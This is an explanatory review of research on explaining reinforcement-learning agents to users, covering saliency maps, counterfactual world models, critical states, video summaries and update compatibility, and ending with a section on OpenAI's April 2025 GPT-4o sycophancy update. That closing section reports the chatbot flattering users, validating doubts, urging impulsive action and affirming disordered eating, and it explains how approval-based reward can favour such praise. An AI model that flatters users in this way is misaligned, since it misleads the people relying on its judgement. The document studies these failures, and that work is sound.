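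The researchers told participants to think of the bright areas as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it suggests more than the calculation supports. A bright fort means that the agent's estimate would change if the fort were different. It doesn't show whether more health would make the fort a better or worse target, or what the agent plans to do.

### What the participants learned

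Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). The reward bars seem to have contributed more. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = .012), but the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086).

Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its long-term score, 36 had seen reward bars. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, for instance by starting suicide missions, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

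Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated the danger of harming its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. If half the participants saw the bars, all eight would be in that half by chance about once in 256 times. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers singled out this result from 18 categories after reading the answers. Roughly seven in eight of the people who saw the bars missed the flaw. Still, those eight found a flaw that the agent's good record concealed, and such discoveries should make trust more accurate.

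Predicting the agent's next attack was harder than describing its general approach. Participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions, and the value of an explanation depended on the situation. At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both displays did worst. Some people in that group tried to take everything into account when a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, would have given the right answer. The group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

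Participants struggled to predict the agent's most surprising decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than random guessing. For one of these decisions, every participant who had seen only reward bars was wrong. They may have needed the saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health mattered. In another case, 77 per cent of participants failed to foresee that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, and most of those who did foresee it had seen reward bars.

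Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so the predictions measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. An explanation might still have helped them make sense of a surprising attack afterwards. Anderson and colleagues measured understanding and did not ask about trust, so their results can't show whether the explanations affected trust as well. A person who understands an agent better may trust it more or less, and the eight participants who found the flaw had good reason to trust it less.

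### Plausible stories about saliency maps

Saliency maps have misled experts as well as beginners. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about trained agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Only three of these claims came with further evidence. Some claims were also impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

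Atrey and colleagues then tested some popular interpretations of saliency maps. One came from the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and can score heavily by opening a tunnel to the top rows. A trained agent's saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, which has been interpreted as a sign that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If that were true, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and dimmer in others. Learning to aim at tunnels doesn't by itself explain why the brightness would depend on the tunnel's position.

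They also studied an agent in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was nearly always bright on the maps, as if the agent were using it as a guide. When the researchers froze the displayed score, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse to varying degrees, but the score stayed about as bright. In a third test, they found no meaningful link between how bright an enemy was and how close it was to the player, although the maps had seemed to show one.

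"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Anderson and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their strategy-game maps by changing objects in ways that make sense within the game. Users still have to come up with their own explanation of how a highlighted object relates to an action, and even a false explanation may make the action seem less surprising.

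Saliency maps do not reliably help people predict what an agent will do. In an experiment described in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the moves of a Pac-Man agent equally well from saliency maps and from ordinary screenshots, though the two displays sometimes led them to different predictions. In one situation, 75 per cent of the people with screenshots thought the agent would go left, nearly all because of a cherry there, while 60 per cent of those with saliency maps thought it would keep going down.

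### The agent that could not make coffee

When an agent does something unexpected, users often want to know why it didn't do what they had in mind. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in research on reinforcement learning, although they may be especially useful to people who can't change the agent but can change its surroundings.

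*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining an agent's choices to people without AI training. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a certain action. Some agents already learn one to practise in simulation. A world model can show what would have followed from the action the user wanted, but the user can usually imagine that already. Singh and colleagues therefore added a reverse world model, which takes an action and its result and predicts the situation that came before. They trained it on the agent's own experience, played backwards.

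Suppose a coffee recipe requires milk and somebody has moved the cow. The agent goes to the cow's old position and gets no further, but the user expected it to collect the milk. The world model predicts the result of collecting milk. The reverse model works back from this result and produces a picture of the kitchen with the cow in its old place. The user can compare this picture with the real kitchen to see what went wrong.

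Seventy people tested the method online. They watched videos of an agent failing at four fictional coffee recipes, one of which might use lava as an ingredient, so that ordinary kitchen knowledge would help little. They also saw four still images from each attempt, and for 37 participants, each image came with a picture from the reverse model. Participants then diagnosed the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, which gave them a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

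| Cause of the failure | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Someone moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Someone removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **27%** |

All these differences were statistically significant. The people who saw the extra pictures were also more satisfied with the information (p = 0.004) and reported a lower mental workload (p < 0.001) and more trust (p = 0.034). They took about as long as the others, three and a half to four minutes per recipe. Extra information had slowed people down in the strategy game, but it covered six kinds of reward and several kinds of influence, whereas a picture of the expected kitchen needs little interpretation.

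The test favoured the method in one important respect. To produce failures with known causes, Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agent, training it so narrowly that it could handle only one arrangement of the kitchen. The reverse model was also trained on only that arrangement, so participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures. A more capable agent would have trained in many kitchens, and a reverse model might then produce any of several pictures, some of which differ from the real kitchen in ways that don't matter.

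The comparison group received no explanation, so the experiment could not test whether a photograph of the kitchen used in training would have helped as much as the reverse model.

### More trust in an agent that failed

Both groups saw the same agent fail four times, which gave them little reason to trust it, yet the group that received explanations trusted it more. Ratings of the scouting partner also rose after it reported that a weak sensor was at fault.

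The higher trust is better justified if users can act on what they learn. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent makes coffee 95 per cent of the time in its familiar kitchen and never in a changed one. If somebody moves something on one day in three, an owner who doesn't know the cause of the failures gets coffee on about 63 per cent of days. An owner who does know can put everything back and get coffee on about 95 per cent of days. The second owner is right to trust the agent more because it is more dependable for them, even though the agent itself has not improved.

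Singh and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help people in this way, but they didn't let participants rearrange the kitchen and try again. Their questionnaire also combined eight answers into a single trust score. A calibrated user would trust this agent a good deal in the familiar kitchen and very little elsewhere, but a single score can't show whether participants had learned to make that distinction. Asking about the original and rearranged kitchens separately would have shown whether they had.

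It is also unclear whether participants were rating the agent that made the coffee or the report that explained its failures, since one statement on the scale, "I am wary of the tool", could refer to either. The report deserved more trust when it included the useful pictures, so some of the increase in trust may have been justified for the report but not for the agent.

Researchers often count any increase in trust as a success. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much earlier work on explainable AI measures whether explanations increase trust, satisfaction or perceived usefulness. These measures cannot distinguish a well-informed user from one who has merely been reassured. Expert opinion has the same limitation. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) present a method that diagrams how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another.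 They tested how faithful its explanations were to the agent, but their evidence that it helps people comes from a small study in which experts said they found it useful.

### Confidence and accuracy

Towers and colleagues compared what people thought of an explanation with how much they learned from it. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die as soon as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to identify the goal behind each one. Random guesses would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

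The table compares all the answers with those that people gave when they felt confident or very confident.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 35% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action in words | 29% | 55% | 28% |
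| Saliency map | 23% | 47% | 24% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The forecast of rewards worked well for the agent whose goal was to die, which people identified about half the time, because only its forecast showed negative rewards. For the other three goals, the forecast was hardly better than guessing.

When people saw saliency maps, they gave confident answers almost half the time, but those answers were no better than chance. The most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. They may have assumed that whatever was bright on the map was the agent's goal.

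Participants also rated how well they had understood each kind of explanation. They rated the description of the next action 3.5 out of 5 and the video 3.6, although the video produced almost twice as many correct answers. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, even though it had the second-best results. Towers and colleagues conclude that people's own ratings can't establish whether an explanation works. By this standard, participants' success at diagnosing failures in Singh and colleagues' study is much stronger evidence than their satisfaction or trust.

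The design of the test may explain some of the poor results. Each person answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, and several found the instructions confusing. The agents also made some moves that didn't suit their goals. A description of the next action was unlikely to reveal a long-term goal, and it might be more useful if people had to predict the next few seconds of play. But a user who felt sure of an agent's goal after reading such a description would not realise how little they had learned.

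### When explanations increase over-reliance

Explanations that make people confident but not accurate could lead them to accept bad decisions. The best evidence comes from AI systems that give advice on separate questions, not from RL agents. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer to every question. Some participants saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence in it, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

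People were more accurate when they worked with the AI. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

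These effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI judges 50 reviews and gets 42 right and 8 wrong. Suppose also, using invented figures, that explanations raise the share of good advice people accept from 94 to 97 per cent, and the share of bad advice from 40 to 55 per cent. People then judge about 1.3 more reviews correctly because they accept more good advice, and 1.2 fewer because they accept more bad advice. Their average score hardly changes, although they have become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If a mistake could injure someone, this would be a bad trade-off.

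According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't judge its content. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly describes studies in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. But it also finds disagreement in the literature, including studies in which people given explanations did better than either people alone or the AI alone.

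The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiments were also an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and become more careful. An explanation seems less dangerous when people can check the answer. Checking is hard with an RL agent, whose actions may bring a benefit only much later.

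*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the same data and questions whether over-reliance is the right name for the problem. It attributes most of the loss to people accepting the advice in the wrong cases. If a system is right 84 per cent of the time, someone who accepts 84 per cent of its recommendations relies on it to a reasonable extent overall, but may still reject good advice and accept bad. Such a person needs to know which recommendations to doubt, and making them more suspicious in general would not help much.

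Some explanations do warn people that an agent might fail. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) accept that earlier experiments mostly found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but argue that this is not inevitable. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), their finding shows that explanations help when they reveal where and why an AI might fail. The pictures of the expected kitchen do this by drawing attention to a limitation of the agent, whereas a saliency map gives no such warning.

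Designers can also make people think before they accept a recommendation. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that requiring people to engage with an explanation before deciding reduces over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests asking users why the recommendation might be wrong. Such questions take time and can be unpopular. One experiment the paper describes found that, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Bansal and colleagues tried a gentler approach, having the AI also give reasons for the alternative answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because people who doubted an answer still didn't know the right one.

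People using an RL agent often have to decide whether to let it act at all. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback, saw explanations of how its behaviour had changed, and then decided whether to delegate a task to it or do the task themselves. One group saw the situation in which they had given the feedback, another saw random situations, and a third saw situations chosen to highlight a contrast in behaviour. The groups were about equally satisfied, and people felt that the familiar situation best showed the effect of their feedback. But the group that saw the contrasting situations delegated most often, and it was the only group in which the agents people chose were significantly better than the agents they rejected.

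## Showing users an agent's behaviour before they rely on it

People can also watch an agent work before they rely on it. An owner who has seen a recording of the heating controller starting the heat pump at three in the morning will hardly be surprised when it does so at home. If the recording raises the probability the owner assigns to this action from 1 in 20 to 9 in 10, the surprise falls from 4.3 bits to 0.15.

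Deciding what to show is difficult because an agent may act in millions of situations, most of them routine, and a user will watch for a few minutes at most. An agent's overall record is little help, as KataGo's showed. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose showing people the agent's critical states, the few situations in which its choice of action greatly affects its expected reward.

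### Critical states

A state counts as critical if the agent's best action is much better than its average one, according to its own Q-values:

highest Q-value − average Q-value > t

The average covers all the available actions, and t is a threshold that the designers choose. The difference is the agent's estimate of the reward it would lose by picking an action at random.

At three in the morning, the heating controller's Q-values were −1 for heating and −4.5 for waiting. The average is −2.75, and heating is better than this by 1.75. Suppose the controller could also heat at midnight. Heating would again be worth −1, but waiting would be worth −0.9, the discounted value of heating at three instead. The average would be −0.95, and waiting would be better than this by only 0.05. With a threshold of 1, only three o'clock is a critical state.

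Huang and colleagues also define critical states for agents that choose their actions partly at random. These are states where the policy has low entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that takes the same action 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. This definition works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice matters little, so the researchers trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness as well as success. They still found the Q-values more reliable, because an agent can learn to collect the reward for randomness through quirks of the simulator.

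A user who looks through an agent's critical states may notice that it takes the wrong action in one of them. The states may also include a harmless situation, such as an empty pedestrian crossing where a car treats stopping as essential, or omit a dangerous one, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road where there is no crossing. The user can then refuse to use the agent, or use it and take control whenever a pedestrian appears.

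The missing situation is the hardest to notice because the user has to think of it without a prompt. The calculation can't identify it either. If an agent has not learned that hitting pedestrians is heavily penalised, its Q-values for braking and driving on will be similar, so the situation will not count as critical.

Users can also mistake a good decision for an error, as with the heating at three. Huang and colleagues leave open whether users should trust an agent that performs well but has critical states that make no sense to those users. The researchers suspect they should not, because such an agent may fail in situations outside its training. But the person's judgement may be wrong, as it was with AlphaGo's move 37.

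### Whether people would take control

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to each kind of mistake. They recruited 72 people online to judge agents for Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They put together each set of critical states by hand so that it contained at most one mistake. One group saw a correct set. Four others each saw a set with a wrong action, a missing situation, a clearly harmless situation, or an arguably harmless one. The sixth group saw no situations and learned only that the agent "wins in 95% of cases".

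All participants then looked at six moments from the game and said whether they would take control. It had been agreed beforehand that only two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the agent's paddle.

Wrong actions reduced trust the most. People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and harmless situations did not significantly change these ratings. They may have made people somewhat more willing to take control, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

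People who saw the correct set tended to take control less often at the two critical moments than people who knew only the winning percentage. Almost half of them still would have taken control from an agent they had just seen handle similar moments correctly. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt in situations they had not seen because Pong is so simple. If people give a car the same benefit of the doubt, they will overlook the mistake that most requires their attention.

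In the second experiment, the researchers used two agents they had trained to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. The agent with much less training crashed slightly more often, once every 640 steps on average compared with once every 700, but it failed in a few simple situations that the better agent could handle. To select the critical states, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps by each agent and took the most critical tenth. They sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and showed the most critical one from each group.

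Sixty people judged both agents. Some saw the critical states, others a minute of continuous driving, and others situations chosen at random. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also tended to give the better agent higher trust ratings, but this difference was not statistically significant.

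This is fairly good evidence that critical states can show people a difference between the agents that barely appears in the crash rates. But the people who saw them were also less inclined to take control from either agent, including the one that failed in simple traffic. They rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of pictures and never had to do so in a moving car. The experiment therefore measured intended reliance, and people may behave differently when they have only a second to decide.

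### Short video summaries

A single moment can be hard to interpret without what came before and after it, so some researchers show people short video clips. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier program, HIGHLIGHTS, that automatically compiles clips into summaries of an agent's strategy. It runs the agent in simulation, scores the importance of each situation by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, and keeps clips of the highest-scoring ones. A later version leaves out clips that are too similar to each other. In two experiments with 40 and 48 people, participants identified the better of two agents for the video game Ms. Pacman more often with these summaries than with clips selected without regard to importance.

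For a version of the game with nine actions, Huber and colleagues changed the formula to use the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. Their agents hardly ever tried some of these actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary.

The formula used to select scenes can determine what a user sees. Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff can turn left, turn right or go straight ahead, with Q-values of 10, 10 and −20. The original HIGHLIGHTS formula would give the scene a high score because the highest value exceeds the lowest by 30. The formula for critical states would also give it a high score, because the highest value exceeds the average by 10. The revised HIGHLIGHTS formula would leave the scene out because the difference between the two highest values is 0.

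In the main experiment, 133 people saw summaries of three Pacman agents with different rewards. One agent earned points in the usual way, another only for eating power pills, and a third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips, chosen either by the revised program or at random. Half the participants also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the one that scored more points. Without saliency maps, people who saw the selected clips were right in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average. People who saw random clips were right in 1.6, hardly better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. The selected clips also helped people identify which objects mattered to each agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either result. When people had saliency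 maps, the selected clips still helped them identify important objects but did not significantly improve their choice of agent.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) examined how summaries of an agent's behaviour can mislead. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of time. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching the far side, so it never tried to cross.

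The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who each watched several kinds of summary and thought the agents were human players. Clips of only the most favourable moments did not show the agents' abilities accurately. Clips of only the worst moments made the good agent look weaker than it was and led people to think that all three agents failed about equally. Mixing common and rare situations gave a better picture overall, but no type of summary worked for every agent. A video with one clip of each type was among the least successful, perhaps because the variety confused people.

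People were about equally confident with most kinds of summary, although their accuracy varied a great deal. People who see a misleading summary therefore have little warning that something is missing.

None of the summaries made the third agent's problem clear. Viewers tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its difficulty was that it would not jump onto the logs. The scoring makes it hard to say how far they misunderstood, because Sequeira and Gervasio measured an agent's need for practice by where it died. This agent never entered the river and so never died there, which means that a viewer who correctly answered that it needed practice in the river would have lowered the score.

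### Watching an agent learn

Some agents keep learning after people start using them, so an early recording may soon be out of date. Users can watch the agent change but may misunderstand how it does so. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people clips from the early, middle and late stages of training. One simulated robot learned to clean a room without breaking the vases, and another learned to push a box of medicine across a table.

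Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose along with its actual rewards, but their accounts of how the robots learned were less accurate. When they described how the robots made decisions, they most often mentioned goals, planning or weighing expected outcomes (90 statements), and less often past experience (65) or undirected trial and error (49). One participant thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, when it was actually correcting a table of values using a rule like the heating controller's.

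In earlier interviews, some of the nine participants thought an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The questions may have encouraged such answers, since those in the interviews were about the agent's "brain" and those in the larger study were about the robots' goals and knowledge.

False beliefs of this kind could leave people surprised by what an agent does, although Hilpert and colleagues did not measure trust. Someone who thinks the cleaning robot understands that furniture is fragile will expect it to avoid a new lamp. But the robot has learned only that certain positions in the room carry a penalty, so it may drive into the lamp.

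Misunderstanding how an agent learns can also affect how people teach it. Hilpert and colleagues review experiments in which people used rewards to communicate approval, even when this hindered learning. The agent learns to collect rewards, so praise for each promising step can teach it to repeat the steps without finishing the task.

### Judging an update

A person who has corrected an agent needs to know whether the correction helped. *Assessing Policy Updates*, the delegation study from the previous section, tested this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then offered an updated agent.

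The researchers trained six policies before the experiment, each with different preferences about balls and lava. Instead of retraining the agent, the system picked the available alternative that agreed with most of the participant's corrections. All participants who saw a comparison first read that an update could make the agent better or worse. The four groups saw different evidence of the change.

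| Group | What participants saw after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same board | Both versions on the board where the participant had given feedback | 62 |
| Random board | Both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The researchers counted an update as harmful if it did not raise the agent's average score over all 18 boards. People who saw the contrasting board judged 72.7 per cent of these updates correctly, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the same board. The same board was better for judging local changes. When an update was beneficial, 89.8 per cent of people who saw that board chose the version that played better on it, compared with 77.7 per cent of those who saw the contrasting board.

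The researchers attribute the missed harmful updates to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. This is plausible, but people in the same-board group may also have judged what they saw correctly, because an update can improve play on the board where someone gave feedback and make it worse elsewhere. In the group without a demonstration, which received every update automatically, 74 per cent of updates improved play on the feedback board but only 65 per cent improved the average. Someone who assumed that an update helped would have been right about two times in three.

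By the end, the agents in the contrasting group averaged a score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the group without a demonstration. The last group scored lowest partly because its participants could not reject an update. Participants had a bonus at stake when they decided whether to delegate. The contrasting group delegated most often, but only its lead over the random group was statistically significant (p = 0.02). On average, participants in every group considered the agent less skilled than themselves.

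More delegation was justified in this case because the agents were better. But a contrasting board can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 8 points on the eighteenth. Its average score rises by 0.5 points, but the contrasting board shows only the loss, so a sensible user who sees no other board will reject the update.

The method also requires calculating which version is better on each board, which the researchers could do because they had set the points themselves. A designer seldom knows exactly how an owner weighs a cold bedroom against a higher bill, so the designer may not know which situation would show that owner the most important difference.

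### Updates that break expectations

An update can raise an AI system's accuracy and still make it harder to use. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she continues to trust its advice about them.

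Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers tested the effect of compatibility in an online game where people inspected 150 boxes with an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the answer computed, which always gave the correct result but earned nothing. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time and always failed on boxes with certain features, such as those that were both blue and square. Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

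The teams did better when the update introduced no new errors. But when it introduced errors on boxes where players had learned to trust the adviser, teams did worse than those whose adviser received no update.

The effect can be large. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 boxes, and a player who knows its weakness accepts its advice only on those 80, earning $3.20. A new version then makes 15 errors, all on boxes the player used to trust. If the player carries on as before, 65 correct answers earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, leaving 20 cents. The compatibility score is 65/80, or 81 per cent. If the 15 errors had all been among the 20 boxes the player already avoided, the player would still earn $3.20, and could earn $3.40 after learning which five boxes had become safe.

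The player's trust was well calibrated before the update. The update made the adviser more accurate overall, but it now fails on some boxes, and the player trusts it too much on those. After a few expensive mistakes, the player is right to trust it less on them.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible systems are with their earlier versions after ordinary retraining. They trained prediction systems on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Compatibility, the share of the old system's correct cases that the new one also got right, ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. The new system with the lowest score was still better overall than the old one.

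To reduce such errors, they changed what the new system minimises in training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for a new error relative to an error the old version also made. Developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could make the system noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, whose experience may cover different cases, and reports gains that vary widely from user to user.

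These systems advised on separate cases and were not RL agents. The problem could be at least as serious for an RL agent, because a small change in its Q-values can reverse an action, as happened while the heating controller was learning. An update can also change a chatbot's manner without making its answers less accurate. Research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* suggests that even a brief notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure, though users can't learn from a notice alone which of their expectations no longer hold.

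### Situations nobody thought to show

Showing users selected scenes can prepare them only for the behaviour in those scenes. When a program selects the scenes from recordings, rare situations may be missing from the recordings themselves. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of driving by each agent. A situation that arises once in 100,000 steps has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a recording of that length, but a fleet of cars that drives a million steps will encounter it about ten times. KataGo's ring trap would almost certainly not have appeared in such a recording.

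Sequeira and Gervasio also warn that viewers may extrapolate from a few clips to behaviour they have not seen, and that viewers' ideas of how a normal player behaves may mislead them. They suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short description of what each clip is meant to show. A figure such as "never reached the far bank in 2,000 games" would have exposed the Frogger agent's problem immediately, but only if someone had thought to count successful crossings.

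Huang and colleagues propose modelling how people generalise from the scenes they see and adding scenes to correct their mistakes. Huber and colleagues describe a system that lets users specify a situation themselves and ask what the agent would do. A nurse or a driver may well think of a danger that the agent's designers missed. But users can ask about a situation only if they already suspect that the agent might do something unexpected there.

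## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Developers can also fail to look for a problem before release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, or praising them, more than their opinions and plans deserve.

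Much of the surprise in this case was OpenAI's, whereas in the earlier cases it was the person using or watching the system who was surprised. Someone who shares a business plan they believe in may well expect praise, so getting it hardly surprises them and gives them no reason to doubt the answer. Flattery may even lead them to trust the chatbot more, which is itself a harm.

### What happened in April 2025

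About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company did not announce it because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users noticed anyway. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise", said that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and considered this manipulation. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

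By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By then the story had spread, and the blogger Willison (2025) reported that several journalists had contacted him about it.

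### What OpenAI knew and what it supposed

OpenAI published a short account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after an answer.

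OpenAI tested the updated model on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had not explicitly made this part of the hands-on testing, and none of its release tests measured it. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

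The A/B test was not an independent check. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The expert testers had a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written rules for the model's behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

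OpenAI knows what it changed, how the tests came out and when it withdrew the update, but it is less sure of the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, it says each change may have contributed. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account describes retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have shown how much that change contributed. It is plausible, but not established, that the thumbs ratings caused most of the problem.

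### How approval can teach a model to agree

For example, a user might ask about a plan to put all their savings into a food truck. One answer could praise the plan, while another could point out that the budget doesn't account for insurance or the quiet winter months.

Suppose 100 users rate each answer. The praise gets 80 thumbs up and 20 down, and the criticism gets 60 up and 40 down. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average approval is 0.6 for the praise and 0.2 for the criticism. A separate reward signal for quality gives the praise 0.3 and the criticism 0.9. The developer combines the two signals with a weight w:

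total reward = w × quality + (1 − w) × approval

| | Praise the plan | Criticise the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Approval | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total reward if w = 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Total reward if w = 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The criticism gets the higher reward when quality has most of the weight. If w falls below 0.4, the praise gets the higher reward, even though the answers and users' ratings of them haven't changed. OpenAI suspects this kind of shift when it says that its changes weakened the main reward signal.

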